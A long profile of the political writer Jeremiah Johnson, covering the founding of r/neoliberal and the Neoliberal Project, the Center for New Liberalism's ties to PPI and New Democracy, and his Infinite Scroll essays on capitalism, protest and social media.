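# Jeremiah Johnson: the Center for New Liberalism, Infinite Scroll and his writing on AI politics

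## From a Reddit forum to the Neoliberal Project, 2017 to 2020

Jeremiah Johnson is an American political writer and podcaster. He co-founded the Neoliberal Project, a network of young centre-left Democrats now called the Center for New Liberalism (CNL), and he writes Infinite Scroll, a newsletter about politics and internet culture. His name is likely to come up in debates about the future of the Democratic Party, in essays on how people behave online and, more recently, in commentary on the politics of artificial intelligence. CNL's biography page, *Jeremiah Johnson*, lists a master's degree in statistics and earlier work in consulting and data science.

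### Neoliberals, shills and socialists

Most people who say "neoliberal" mean it as a criticism. NPR's *Who Is The Neoliberal Shill Of The Year?* (2019), however, defined neoliberalism neutrally as the belief that prosperity follows when national and international institutions support free trade in goods, ideas and capital. NPR dated the ideology to the 1930s and its heyday to the 1970s onwards. The journal article *Neoliberalism and its Interlocutors* says that in ordinary speech today the word has become "simply a term of abuse". A 2022 *Washington Post* article, which CNL excerpted under the heading *CNL In The Washington post*, noted that left-wing populists apply the word to Democrats they accuse of selling out to Wall Street, while right-wing populists apply it to conservatives they accuse of helping "woke capitalism".

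Johnson's circle uses the word "neoliberal", half in jest, in a milder sense. In October 2019, Brown Political Review interviewed the unnamed person behind the group's Twitter account for *BPR Interviews*. The magazine summarised the group's position as support for markets to create wealth and a safety net to share it. The interviewee rejected some earlier neoliberal policies, including some of the austerity of the Reagan and Thatcher years and Bill Clinton's policies on crime and welfare. Members mostly agreed on trade, immigration and criminal justice, but on little about health care. The interviewee saw a neoliberal case for government insurance for everyone and another for no government role at all.

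Housing suited them better. The YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement wants to allow more homes to be built, chiefly by loosening zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. The interviewee said it appealed because many self-described neoliberals were young people living in expensive cities. A newer term, "abundance", extends the idea to infrastructure and clean energy. Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026) traces the slogan to a 2025 book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who want Democrats to build more by cutting red tape. Logue notes in *The New Liberals' Mission to Reorient the Democratic Party* that many users of Johnson's forum were arguing for this well before the book.

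The forum and the Neoliberal Project grew out of the 2016 Democratic presidential primary, in which Hillary Clinton beat Bernie Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist. Sanders did well enough that parts of the radical left that had disdained elections began to think they could win some, according to Washington Monthly. The two camps disagreed over policy. On health care, for example, democratic socialists want Medicare for All, a single public insurer, while centrists would rather repair the present system than replace it. During the primary, Sanders supporters began calling Clinton's supporters "neoliberal shills", a shill being someone paid to feign enthusiasm.

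### Taking over an empty forum

Reddit consists of many separate forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject. Volunteer moderators run them, and WNYC Studios' *The League of Extraordinary Trolls* explains that these volunteers both make and enforce the rules. Moderators therefore largely decide what a subreddit is for, which makes an abandoned one with a striking name worth having.

Johnson joined Reddit in 2011, while studying for his master's at the University of Georgia, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR)'s *The New Old Liberals* (2024), the fullest profile of him. By 2016 he was spending time on r/BadEconomics, a forum for discussing economic papers and news. In his November 2024 essay *A User's Guide to Building a Subculture*, he recalls that election stories were crowding out the economics. Some users proposed a separate forum where the same people could argue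 about politics, and since most of them had backed Clinton, he joked that they should call it r/neoliberal. That subreddit already existed but was empty, and the group moved there in February 2017.

The forum grew quickly. A hostile article, *The Sad Saps of Neoliberal Reddit Trying to Make Globalism Cool Again* (2019), survives in an extract on a blog from that year, though its contents suggest it was written in 2017. It quotes a founder called "Ocean", evidently Johnson, whose Reddit username is MrDannyOcean. He wanted a place for both joking around and serious discussion of policy and research. The forum had fewer than 100 subscribers when his group arrived and 25,000 when the article appeared. The moderators scheduled discussion topics and ran a book club, which was then reading Tim Harford's *The Undercover Economist*.

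One of those moderators was Colin Mortimer, a student at the University of Connecticut. Johnson was by then a data scientist in consumer research. The two met through the forum but describe its origin differently. In *A New Chapter*, Mortimer (2020) says it began as a place for economics undergraduates to discuss econometrics, until strangers flooded in wanting political discussion free of populists. In Johnson's version, the whole point of leaving r/BadEconomics was to discuss politics. The Twitter interviewee said that Donald Trump's victory had blown up the political centre and that somebody had to "pick up the pieces". Each account dates from at least two years after the event, and Mortimer wrote his to announce a merger with a think tank, which favours a story of modest students overtaken by demand. The accounts do agree that the name began as a retort to an insult.

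Sam Bowman, then at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, had tried the same retort before the Reddit group, embracing the label in 2016. The Twitter interviewee said that the group had not copied Bowman and considered the British version more libertarian.

The group opened its Twitter account, @ne0liberal, in May 2017, at first only to repost material from the forum. Nobody cared, the interviewee told Brown Political Review, and the operators switched to a mix of memes, borrowed content and their own commentary on the news. In the summer of 2018 the forum's leaders brought everything under one name, the Neoliberal Project, which CJR describes as part think tank and part political action group. A podcast hosted by Johnson and the first in-person meetups started that year. Johnson also organised charity drives on the subreddit. By 2021 they had raised more than a third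 of a million dollars for causes such as malaria nets and deworming, he told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with money and time.

Money for the project itself was scarcer, and everyone worked unpaid. CJR reports that the project covered its running costs through Patreon, a site where supporters pledge regular sums, and an online shop selling stickers with messages such as "Turn Golf Courses into Housing". Mortimer remembers the volunteers paying for the website and travel themselves, which is compatible with the stickers bringing in little money. In September 2019, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, fifth cohort* (2019), a list of grants on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, included one to Mortimer for career development and for exploring "the marketing of neoliberal ideas through social media". A month later the Twitter interviewee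 described spending a recent grant, presumably the same one, on the podcast, the meetups, the stickers and an online magazine called *Exponents*.

CNL's biography of Johnson dates the organisation to 2017, which is when the forum began, but the Neoliberal Project became a named body in 2018. CJR reports that Johnson and Mortimer started CNL in 2020, but the same profile describes them running the Neoliberal Project two years earlier. The 2020 date can only be when the project joined a think tank and first used the CNL name, for a policy arm. Sources also differ on the number of founders. CJR and CNL's biography of Johnson mention only Johnson and Mortimer, while some accounts include a third person, Matthew Parlmer, among the leaders who consolidated the project in 2018.

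### How a joke recruited people

Johnson attributes this success largely to the name. In the Effective Altruism Forum session, he argued that the organisation would not exist if the forum had been called r/NewLiberal. In his account, "neoliberal" drew attention because it annoyed some people and amused others, and attacks from outside then gave members a sense of belonging. He added that Vice, Gawker and NPR had all profiled the community before anyone had thought of the Neoliberal Project. His chronology may be imprecise, since NPR's programme about the group's annual contest aired in March 2019, months after the project had its name.

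His 2024 essay draws on the experience to advise anyone starting a subculture to give people a flag to stand under, let them develop symbols and private jokes, be willing to fight rivals, and look after the place where they meet. The neoliberals put a globe emoji beside their names on social media, in answer to the socialists' red rose. They adopted the slogan "taco trucks on every corner" after a leader of Latinos for Trump used the phrase on television in 2016 as a warning about immigration. The forum found the idea delightful, and the slogan briefly expressed support for both immigration and lighter regulation of small business. Johnson says a newcomer who gets the reference feels the small thrill of being an insider.

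Irony also lets people try on an unpopular label with little risk. A person can add the globe emoji as a joke and decide later whether they mean it. Johnson told CJR, "you're always steeped in irony, but you also kind of mean it."

The Neoliberal Shill Bracket shows the method at full stretch. It began as a misunderstanding. Early in 2018 a colleague named Connor suggested "doing a bracket for March", meaning that the group's members should bet among themselves on March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. Mortimer thought he meant a knockout contest between the people who followed the account. He had drawn up the bracket and begun posting it before Connor explained. (The Twitter interviewee tells this story in the first person and CJR tells it about Mortimer, so the interviewee was almost certainly Mortimer.)

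The organisers choose economists, pundits, politicians and popular users from their part of Twitter and pair them off, the public votes, and the winner of the final becomes Chief Neoliberal Shill of the year. Contestants have made campaign posters. Some have bought votes, and when the organisers catch it they rerun the match. The contest recruits well because contestants who want to win have to ask their own followers to vote, and those followers must visit @ne0liberal to do it. Some stay for the memes and then read the political commentary, a route the interviewee called "a pretty good pipeline". The interviewee also credited the bracket with first bringing the account to wide notice.

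Noah Smith, a widely read economics columnist, won in 2018, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias won in 2019. The joke contest persuaded Smith to define neoliberalism on the group's terms, but it did not convert him. He later wrote that holding the title had made him reconsider what the word meant, and he sketched a neoliberal manifesto built on free trade, globalisation and strong welfare states in rich countries. He also wrote that he was not really a neoliberal. In 2019 he was backing Elizabeth Warren for president, a candidate the Twitter interviewee refused to count as a neoliberal.

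Mortimer claims more for the 2020 edition, telling CJR that "at least on the margins, it changed housing policy in Colorado." The edition paired Emily Hamilton, a housing policy analyst, with Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado. Seeking votes, Hamilton pressed Polis to roll back the state's restrictions on house-building, and he replied, "Get those policies to my desk and I'll sign 'em!" CJR reports that he did so four years later.

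The sequence of events fits that claim, but little else supports it. Polis promised only to sign a bill, which legislators would first have to pass, and his cheerful reply suggests that he already liked the idea. Four years also left time for other influences, including a YIMBY movement that was pressing for such laws independently of the Twitter contest. Crediting the bracket would require a legislator or an aide to say that the exchange had put housing on the agenda, and CJR quotes only Mortimer, whose organisation runs the contest. The joke competition did get a sitting governor to commit himself publicly on zoning, a subject most voters rarely think about.

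*The Sad Saps* was less favourable, describing the forum's humour as hollow and borrowed. It also reported, as a criticism, that Ocean himself regarded the memes as a gateway to the serious economic threads, though Johnson would probably accept that description.

### Joining the Progressive Policy Institute

On 10 February 2020 the Neoliberal Project, which had taken its name from an insult to Hillary Clinton's supporters, joined the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a centrist Democratic think tank in Washington. PPI was founded in 1989 and became known for supplying ideas to Bill Clinton. PPI's *Young Neoliberals Link Up With PPI* (2020) reported that the project had 34,000 Twitter followers, meetup networks in 20 cities, more than 250,000 podcast downloads, and dozens of Facebook groups and pages. Will Marshall, PPI's president, said the newcomers filled a gap between right-wing populism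 and democratic socialism.

These are the partners' own figures, from a press release, and they measure reach. A quarter of a million downloads over nearly two years of episodes could come from a few thousand regular listeners. The meetups are better evidence of commitment, since attending one takes an evening, and Mortimer put attendance in the thousands.

Sources disagree about whether the move made Johnson an employee of PPI. CJR says that he and Mortimer became the project's first full-time employees. PPI's release made Mortimer director of the project and an economic policy analyst, but it listed Johnson, who ran the podcast and digital programming, as a non-resident fellow, a title that think tanks usually give to outside affiliates. In May 2020 Palladium (2020), a magazine that interviewed him for its podcast, still called the project "a partner organization" of PPI. The release is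 the more reliable source for February 2020, and Johnson's own account supports it. In the Effective Altruism Forum session, which dates from 2021 since it mentions Angela Merkel's approaching retirement, he said that PPI had formally employed him for only about eight months. He seems to have joined the staff most of a year after Mortimer did.

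## The Center for New Liberalism and the abundance movement, 2020 to 2026

### Two names, then one

The word "neoliberal" had drawn a crowd on Reddit but was less useful in Washington. In 2020, the year they joined the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), the founders launched the Center for New Liberalism (CNL) for what they called their more intellectual work. CNL published policy papers, hosted members of Congress and held a conference in March 2022. The Neoliberal Project kept the podcast, the chapters and the jokes. PPI's podcast notice *The Neoliberal Project Joins PPI to Discuss Their International Week of Action* (2021) listed Johnson as policy director of CNL and director of the Neoliberal Project.

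In his question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2021, Johnson called CNL "essentially just a new wrapper on the same ideas", useful where "neoliberal" might scare people off. One questioner was tired of explaining the label and wanted the London chapter to become the London New Liberals. Johnson replied that chapters could already use whichever name suited their city. He expected the whole project to move toward the "New Liberal" name as it did more serious advocacy.

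Johnson argued that lobbying depends on access because officials have little time and everyone wants some of it. In his view, "an ounce of access is worth a pound of attention", and a pound of attention is worth ten pounds of ideas. The group planned to use its online following and chapters to get attention, and then use that attention to gain access to officials. A provocative label helps attract attention but makes access harder to gain. Johnson said that some senior politicians had told the group they agreed with it but kept quiet because they avoided ideological labels.

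In September 2022 the whole organisation took the CNL name. In the Center for New Liberalism's *Our New Website and a New(ish) Name*, Johnson, Mortimer and their organising director, Markose Butler, explained that having two names and two websites confused people and that many chapters already called themselves New Liberals. They also wanted to stop losing time to "arguments over nomenclature". The Twitter account and the podcast kept their old names at first and changed them later, while the subreddit is still r/neoliberal.

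Johnson gave a shorter explanation in April 2024, during a live stream on Twitch. He told a viewer that "neoliberal" was a great word "when what you want to do is get in fights on the internet", but less good for recruiting members of Congress. Mortimer played down the name change, saying, "All we did was change a letter and add a space." CJR, which reported Johnson's exchange with the viewer, dates the change to six months after the group joined PPI, or about August 2020. The CNL name probably first appeared then, but it did not replace the old one for another two years.

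### New Democracy and the right to endorse

PPI is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities and research bodies, which may not endorse candidates. On 29 June 2023 CNL moved to PPI's sister organisation, New Democracy, a 501(c)(4) "social-welfare" group that can take part in elections within limits. New Democracy (2023) announced that CNL's chapters could now support centre-left Democrats in primaries and general elections at every level of government, and that it expected the chapters to supply a field force for 2024. It said it had spent more than $10 million in the previous midterm cycle.

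CJR calls New Democracy a political action committee, but New Democracy's description of itself as a social-welfare organisation fits its tax status better. In practice, CNL remained closely tied to PPI. Will Marshall, PPI's president, had founded New Democracy, and PPI's executive director, Lindsay Lewis, ran it. In 2024 CNL still worked from a back corner of PPI's office.

The new freedom did not bring much power at first. A CJR reporter attended a March 2024 meeting where about thirty members of the Washington chapter discussed strategy. They planned to endorse a local measure for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, although the Democratic Party opposed it. They also liked Joe Vogel, a 27-year-old running for the House in Maryland, who lost his primary in May by about four thousand votes. One member asked whether the chapter's endorsement might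 hurt a candidate. Karl Nielsen, the chapter's leader, answered that it did not carry much weight but that members could still knock on doors.

By 2026 the Center for New Liberalism (CNL) and its chapters were endorsing candidates jointly. CNL's press room lists endorsements of John Hickenlooper for the US Senate in March, with the Denver chapter, and Sara Hernandez for the California state senate in April, with the Los Angeles chapter. Endorsing Hickenlooper is weak evidence of influence, because he was a sitting senator who already had ties to CNL. His campaign manager had spoken at its members' retreat the previous October. An endorsement in an open local race, such as one for a state senate seat, would be a better test. In February 2026 Greg Schultz, who had managed Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, joined CNL as a senior adviser.

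As CNL became more of a campaigning body, Johnson moved from managing it towards hosting its podcast. In 2021 he described himself as one of the project's founders and directors, who helped run it day to day and managed its local chapters and podcast. By June 2023 Mortimer was CNL's director. In June 2024 CJR counted Johnson among CNL's five staff members and also called him a political consultant. The Center for New Liberalism now lists him as "Co-founder & Podcast Host" and describes him as a former leader of the organisation. Mortimer runs CNL, and in October 2025 his deputy was Tobin Stone, who had earlier made several of the "Dark Brandon" memes that showed Biden shooting lasers from his eyes.

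### Counting the chapters

CNL's size is harder to pin down than its leadership, because the published figures do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Chapters worldwide | Chapters in the US | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | over 70 | not given | not given | Progressive Policy Institute |
| September 2022 | over 80 | not given | not given | Center for New Liberalism |
| November 2022 | more than 80 | not given | over 10,000 | *Washington Post* article, excerpted by the Center for New Liberalism |
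| June 2023 | over 70 | 55 | not given | New Democracy |
| June 2024 | 55 | not given | 11,000 | CJR |
| October 2025 | over 50 | over 40 | not given | Center for New Liberalism |
| August 2026 | 67 | 47 | not given | CNL's list of chapters |

Part of the apparent slump and recovery in the worldwide column comes from inconsistent counting. CJR's count of 55 chapters matches the American figure from a year earlier, so it probably leaves out the chapters abroad, even though CJR mentions active ones in London and Toronto. The American figures are more comparable with one another. They fell from 55 to 47 in about three years, while the number of chapters abroad rose from more than a dozen to twenty.

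CNL may have become stricter about what counts as a chapter. The September 2022 announcement introduced a new process and new requirements for starting one, and such rules tend to reduce the number of mostly inactive groups. Volunteers also graduate, move away or lose interest, and it isn't possible to distinguish the two causes from the totals. Membership was nearly flat, growing by about a thousand between late 2022 and mid-2024, while the subreddit had more than 160,000 subscribers in 2024. Most people who like the jokes never join, and those who do join don't always attend. The Washington chapter had nearly 500 members when the *Post* joined two dozen of them at a pub after a meeting.

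### The programme, and the word "abundance"

The Center for New Liberalism's *What We Believe* sets out what members sign up to. The group takes the YIMBY position on housing and expects more building to help the climate and the economy too. It supports more free trade, with a safety net for people who lose from it. It calls immigration "both a human right and an economic net positive" and wants a legal system that allows more freedom of movement. Its energy policy combines renewables and nuclear power with a carbon price and public money for research. The group also keeps its earlier belief in free markets backed by a strong safety net.

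That last belief separates the group from libertarians. When asked about a list of policies in 2021, Johnson opposed abolishing the minimum wage because of monopsony, the power of an employer with few local rivals to hold wages down. He was also weakly against single-payer health care and preferred the mixed systems of many other rich countries. He thought most of the work on trade was already done and the remaining gains were small to medium, while the gains from immigration would be enormous.

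Much of the programme overlaps with what Democrats now call abundance. The New Atlantis' *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?* traces the term "abundance agenda" to a 2022 article by Derek Thompson in *The Atlantic*, and the idea behind it to pandemic shortages such as the long wait for Covid tests. Johnson's circle had taken up the housing part earlier. Palladium interviewed him in May 2020 about "housing maximalism", among other topics. In 2021 he said that if political backlash were no obstacle, he would like federal control of zoning so that he could liberalise it in every city, though he suspected the constitution forbade it. His podcast guests in 2022 included M. Nolan Gray, a city planner whose book attacks zoning, and Paul Williams, a public housing advocate whom Johnson debated.

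A group can hold an idea early without causing others to adopt it. *Coalitions come first* (Dayton, 2024), an essay for the Niskanen Center think tank, offers a theory of how a group like CNL could matter. People first band together against a rival, then develop a shared identity, and only later work out an ideology to explain what unites them. In Dayton's account, the New Liberals were one of several such groups among Democrats, alongside YIMBY campaigners, writers such as Klein and Yglesias, and experts frustrated by how slowly Biden's climate law was producing projects. Dayton argues that abundance then gave these groups a common doctrine.

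The theory fits r/neoliberal well, since the forum had an enemy and an emoji long before it had a programme. Some of Dayton's details are less reliable. The essay dates the online community to the Covid period, about three years too late, and credits the New Liberals with winning local and state contests without naming any. In 2021 Johnson claimed only that a few members held very local offices, such as seats on city commissions.

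CNL has worked alongside the abundance movement but has not been one of its main organisers. Its leaders contributed an essay to the same issue of Niskanen's journal. The Breakthrough Institute's *Progressives Against Abundance?* names six hosts of the Abundance 2024 conference, and CNL is not among them. CNL's annual summit in October 2025 ended with a panel on abundance that included Representative Josh Harder and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Gillian Pressman of the campaign group YIMBY Action also taught members about grassroots advocacy there. Johnson spoke at the opening reception and chaired a panel on the troubles of the centre-left around the world.

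In *The Dispatch* that same month, Logue placed CNL among a "constellation" of groups that want Democrats either to make room for moderates or to adopt abundance. Most of the others, such as Welcome PAC, are newer. Logue took the group's beliefs from a sticker that lists nine, including "a tech-optimist society" and "deregulating barriers to housing and employment". Logue sees the ninth, "pragmatism over populism", as the core of Democrats' argument about how to win again.

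CNL is also a small part of that argument. Third Way, an older centrist think tank, told Axios in August 2026 that it had more than a hundred people working on a menu of policies for the 2028 presidential candidates. Housing is also no longer CNL's main topic. Of the six items CNL posted in its press room between January and April 2026, two were about Donald Trump's tariffs, two were endorsements, one was an announcement of Schultz's arrival and one was a demand to end a federal immigration operation in Minneapolis. The group also publishes two indices on how members of Congress respond to tariffs. It has kept its older interest in open trade and open societies, while the abundance writers mostly want more building at home.

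According to the Breakthrough Institute, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, argued in *The American Prospect* that abundance was just the latest version of neoliberalism, citing the conference hosts' funders and partners. The institute, itself one of the hosts, replied that the article had shown only that non-profits take money from large philanthropies.

### Too moderate, or not moderate enough

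Some of the more telling criticism of CNL has come from people who like it. Yglesias, the 2019 Shill Bracket winner, told CJR that the group had started as a "memetic response to the DSA", the Democratic Socialists of America, and that "they're in an awkward position, because Biden won." Mocking the Democratic Party's left is a clearer purpose when that wing is rising than when a president the group supports is in office. CJR called the members Biden's "fighters in the meme trenches", a phrase sometimes wrongly credited to *The Washington Post*, and noted that CNL had not criticised his administration's response to the war in Gaza.

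Johnson answered that the group could do most for liberalism by helping Democrats get elected and keeping them committed to it. The problem Yglesias described did not last. Trump's return to office in 2025 gave CNL an opponent on trade and immigration, the two subjects on which its members agree most.

Alix Ollivier, a video game developer who had led the Los Angeles chapter, had a different complaint and let his membership lapse. He thought CNL had abandoned its "progressive libertarian" origins for more moderate positions. Johnson rejects the word "moderate", which to him suggests a person with no beliefs of their own, and CNL's positions on zoning and trade are hardly cautious. But Matti Miranda, the strategist then teaching chapters how to organise, told CJR that the group's job was to say "it's okay to be a moderate".

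Ollivier's case is strongest on immigration. The subreddit promised "free trade, open borders, taco trucks on every corner" in its sidebar. In 2021, Johnson chose open borders when asked which single policy he would change if there were no political consequences. He said he knew of no serious argument against it except the backlash it might provoke, and estimated that it could roughly double the world's output. As a pragmatist, he would meanwhile accept any smaller increases in immigration he could get. By 2024, he and Mortimer were stressing to CJR that they did not support open borders.

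The two statements are consistent if the first describes an ideal and the second a programme, a distinction Johnson himself had drawn in 2021. Even so, he had gone from defending the ideal in public to disowning the label. This shift follows the same logic as the change of name, since "open borders" is another phrase that works in online arguments but puts off congressional offices. CNL's written programme still calls immigration a human right, so its leaders have retreated further in what they say than the organisation has in what it formally supports.

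### Whose money?

The most serious accusation concerns PPI. In "Google's Guardians", an October 2020 article in *The American Prospect*, David Dayen described a network of think tanks and academics who defended Google against antitrust action while taking its money. He put PPI near the top of the list, reported that it had received money from Facebook, Google and Amazon, and singled out its director of technology policy, Alec Stapp. Dayen argued that a think tank linked to Democrats was especially valuable to the companies because it made opposition to regulation look bipartisan.

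MapLight's investigation *Facebook, Google and Amazon pour money into policy shops* had already found that all three companies gave to PPI in 2018. The companies did not disclose the amounts, and PPI does not publish its donors. In March 2019, PPI published a post attacking Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up the three companies. Amazon told MapLight that giving to a group did not mean agreeing with everything it said, and Facebook's website made the same point.

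The donations are well documented, but it is unclear whether they affected PPI's opinions. PPI had long been friendly to business, so it might have opposed Warren's plan without them. The companies also gave very widely. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted 58 organisations that had received money from all three, including the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for tougher enforcement. The suspicion of influence is harder to dismiss because the sums are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether PPI received token gifts or a large share of its budget.

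Neither Dayen nor MapLight mentions CNL or Johnson, and MapLight's findings cover a period before the Neoliberal Project joined PPI. The link to Johnson is indirect. PPI paid his salary from about the start of 2021, so some company money may have helped pay it. In mid-2021 he had Stapp on his podcast for an episode called "Who hates Big Tech?", which brought PPI's case against break-ups to CNL's audience. There is no evidence that a donor asked for this, and Johnson's circle had favoured markets since its Reddit days, when it was funded by stickers and small pledges.

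CNL also kept raising its own money. In 2022 it asked podcast listeners for monthly pledges in return for bonus episodes and a sticker-of-the-month club, according to episode notes collected in Play Podcasts' *The New Liberal Podcast*. New Democracy has funded CNL since 2023. Johnson once joked on Reddit that he could "neither confirm nor deny" rumours that the financier George Soros was paying the group's members, but CJR reports that CNL has had no money from Soros's Open Society Foundations.

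On the April 2024 stream, Johnson volunteered the name of another benefactor, telling about three hundred viewers that he "took SBF's money". FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had paid to fly him and a handful of other non-profit founders to a group house in the Bahamas to get to know one another. The trip must have been before November 2022, when FTX collapsed; a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to effective altruism, and Johnson may have been invited because he had been active in the movement for years. CJR's account mentions the flight and the house, but no grant to Johnson or CNL.

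## Infinite Scroll and the magazine columns

In the spring of 2023, shortly before CNL moved to New Democracy, Johnson started Infinite Scroll, a newsletter on Substack. The best evidence for the date is a footer in a blog's July 2023 repost of his early essay *You Can Lie, But Only A Little* (2023). In it, Substack noted that the newsletter had launched two months before, which points to about May. Reletter's directory page on *Infinite Scroll* supports this date, since it counts 314 issues by June 2026, or almost exactly three years' work at two a week.

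That early essay shows what he wanted the newsletter to do. Shein, a Chinese clothing retailer with a reputation for sweatshop labour, had taken several influencers round a carefully prepared factory. They praised it, and people online turned on them. Johnson wanted to know why people were angry now, when influencers had been promoting Shein for years. He left it to others to decide whether Shein was evil, calling that the least interesting part of the story, "as is usually the case here". He argued that followers forgive exaggeration and even ignorance, but not active help with a cover-up. He also thought that followers feel they know an influencer personally, so they take a lie as a betrayal, which they wouldn't if it came from a chain of shops.

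He also writes the Weekly Scroll, a round-up of the week online, and the Internet Book Club, on books about internet culture. Some posts are only for paying subscribers. He added a podcast in September 2024, and its first guest was an anonymous writer who had posted many invented stories on Reddit. The *Infinite Scroll* page on Play Podcasts lists ten episodes up to February 2026. Six of them came from other shows and events or were also released there, mostly on CNL's own podcast. In December 2025 he invited readers to vote in a Worst Tweets Bracket, similar to the Shill Bracket.

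In September 2024, more than a year after launching the newsletter, Johnson had nearly 200 paid subscribers and hoped to make it "a real job" one day. When he reissued the Shein essay in 2026, he told readers that about 90% of them had subscribed since it first appeared, which suggests that the number of subscribers had grown roughly tenfold. Reletter placed Infinite Scroll 99th in Substack's charts.

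### Blaming capitalism

*Ugh, Capitalism* first ran on Infinite Scroll, and the magazine American Purpose republished it in March 2024. Johnson begins with a stock film character, the disaffected loser who blames everything on "The Man". Audiences used to laugh at this character, but Johnson argues that the same complaint now passes for serious commentary because the speaker blames "capitalism" instead.

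He thinks some people do this for status. A video on how to invest "under late-stage capitalism" gives the same advice as any other investing video, but its title signals that the maker is politically aware. Others find daily life hard and would rather blame a system than themselves, an idea he takes from the writer Clare Coffey. He points out that dogs would still get cancer under socialism. He has more patience with people who are angry about something real, such as housing costs or pollution, but faults them for never explaining how capitalism caused it. He adds that a country they admire, typically Denmark, has usually solved the problem while remaining capitalist.

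The Denmark test is the strongest part of the essay because anyone can apply it, but it is not conclusive. If American companies use their wealth to block reforms that Denmark adopted, American capitalism is part of the explanation even though capitalism in general is not. Johnson's claims about motive are weaker, since he infers them from social media posts and dating profiles in Brooklyn. He admits that everyone signals status, as his own side did with the globe emoji.

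Emma Camp made a similar case in *Capitalism Isn't Why You're Unhappy* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. An obvious objection is that capitalism has always had serious critics, which is a main claim of John Cassidy's long history of them. Coclanis (2025) reviewed that history in *A Partial Explanation*. Johnson grants that a few people make coherent arguments against capitalism and hopes they keep making them, though he thinks they are wrong more often than right.

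A harder objection comes from a survey of young adults. In *Affordability as Democracy*, the political scientist Cathy Cohen (2026) wrote that for many of them, often from poor and racialised communities, unaffordable essentials and the failure of democracy are not new. Cohen was not discussing Johnson, but these young people are very different from the well-paid Brooklynites he mocks, and when they blame the system they may simply be describing their lives. They would still have to work out which policy to change, as Johnson asks.

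### Protest and political violence

In April 2024 Columbia University called in the police to clear an encampment of students protesting against Israel's war in Gaza. Students then set up camps on more than 100 campuses, according to *2024 Student Encampment Protests*, a report by the free-speech group FIRE. In *Caring Isn't Enough*, published that May, Johnson asked how any of this would help people in Gaza.

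Johnson compared the students with the civil rights movement, whose leaders chose Rosa Parks as their test case because she was respectable and sympathetic. They held protests in the morning, near regional airports, so that film of police violence could reach New York in time for the evening news. People who defied segregation on a bus were also confronting the injustice directly, while students who wanted a university to sell shares were, by Johnson's estimate, about four steps away from anything that could help Palestinians. Trinity College Dublin did agree to divest, but it had only three small investments in Israeli companies. He blamed social media for teaching students that protest means doing something loud, because loud, useless acts spread much further there than quiet, effective ones.

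Others paid more attention to the police. On a Harvard podcast, the Ash Center's *Civil Disobedience and Democracy on Campus*, the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad said that campuses had not seen this level of police activity since 1968. FIRE's chronology supports that emphasis, because the camps spread across the country after Columbia called the police. University administrators therefore created some of the publicity that Johnson blamed on the students. Johnson also judged the divestment campaign mainly by the money involved, although such campaigns can also work by shaming their target. He accepted seeking attention, which had built his own organisation, but objected that the students had no plan for using it.

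On 14 July 2024, the day after a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania, Johnson published *What is the purpose of liberalism?* He condemned the attack, even though he believed that Trump would gladly seize authoritarian power and had encouraged political violence, and that the world would be better if Trump died of a heart attack. Johnson explained that he was a liberal before he was a Democrat, a New Yorker or an American, and that a liberal who remembers what liberalism is for condemns political violence, whatever the victim's merits. This principle is harder to apply when a tyrant is already in power, since liberals have made revolutions themselves.

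### Social media and populism

At CNL's summit in October 2025, Johnson and Francis Fukuyama discussed whether the internet was to blame for the worldwide rise of populism. Johnson released the recording the following month. He explained his own view more fully in a podcast conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, apparently in the spring of 2026.

Johnson relies on Martin Gurri's book *The Revolt of the Public*. Gurri argues that elites and institutions have always failed to keep their promises, but that newspapers and broadcasters used to cover for them. When John F. Kennedy's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs collapsed in 1961, the press, in Johnson's telling, treated it as a young president's learning experience. Social media now shows such failures as they happen and makes it easy to organise against those responsible. People in the resulting movements agree on what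 they oppose but rarely on what they want. Johnson counts Occupy Wall Street, Brexit and Trumpism among these movements.

He adds that online platforms reward extremes of every kind. Many more people will click on a video of a 400-pound cake than on one of a four-pound cake. In the same way, a post about oligarchs looting a burning planet will get more attention than one about how good policy can limit the harm from climate change. He argues that liberals are at a disadvantage both because their message is moderate and because they built most of the institutions that people are angry with.

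Some of his evidence does not support this. He cited Gallup polls in which Americans said that crime had risen in about 29 of 32 years, although crime has fallen sharply since the mid-1990s. Mounk objected that this pessimism began before social media, and that people may think badly of places they do not know. Johnson did not explain the pessimism in the early polls. Mounk also doubted that extreme posts persuade many people, since few users see much political content. He suggested that the public might learn to distrust such posts, as it has learned to ask what a ten-second clip leaves out. Johnson thought this too optimistic unless the platforms changed their algorithms.

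His remedy is to build more communities like r/neoliberal and "cultivate your garden" rather than send people out to fight, though he expects liberals to remain underdogs.

### Are the young really worse off?

The conversation with Mounk began with a remark by Kevin O'Leary, a television investor, that it made him sick to see someone on $70,000 a year spend $28 on lunch. In the argument that followed, one side called Generation Z spoiled, and the other said that packing lunches would never buy an $800,000 home. Johnson complained that both sides assumed young people were doing badly. He said that Gen Z's home ownership rate was well above that of millennials at the same age, and that its members earned more than earlier generations had, even after inflation. Unemployment had been below 5% for five years. Yet consumer sentiment was lower than during the stagflation of the 1970s or the Great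 Recession, and he attributed much of the gap to the media.

Other housing figures are less encouraging. According to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Reports related to Affordability*, the median age of first-time buyers rose from 29 in 1980 to 38 in 2024. Half of renting households spend at least 30% of their income on rent, up from 41% in 2001. Both sets of figures can be right because they use different comparisons. Millennials reached their twenties around the time of the Great Recession, so it is easy for another generation to do better than they did, while Aspen's comparison for buyers goes back to 1980. The housing writer Kevin Erdmann, in *Housing needs supply-siders, again*, adds that health care costs partly justify the feeling that average people can't get by.

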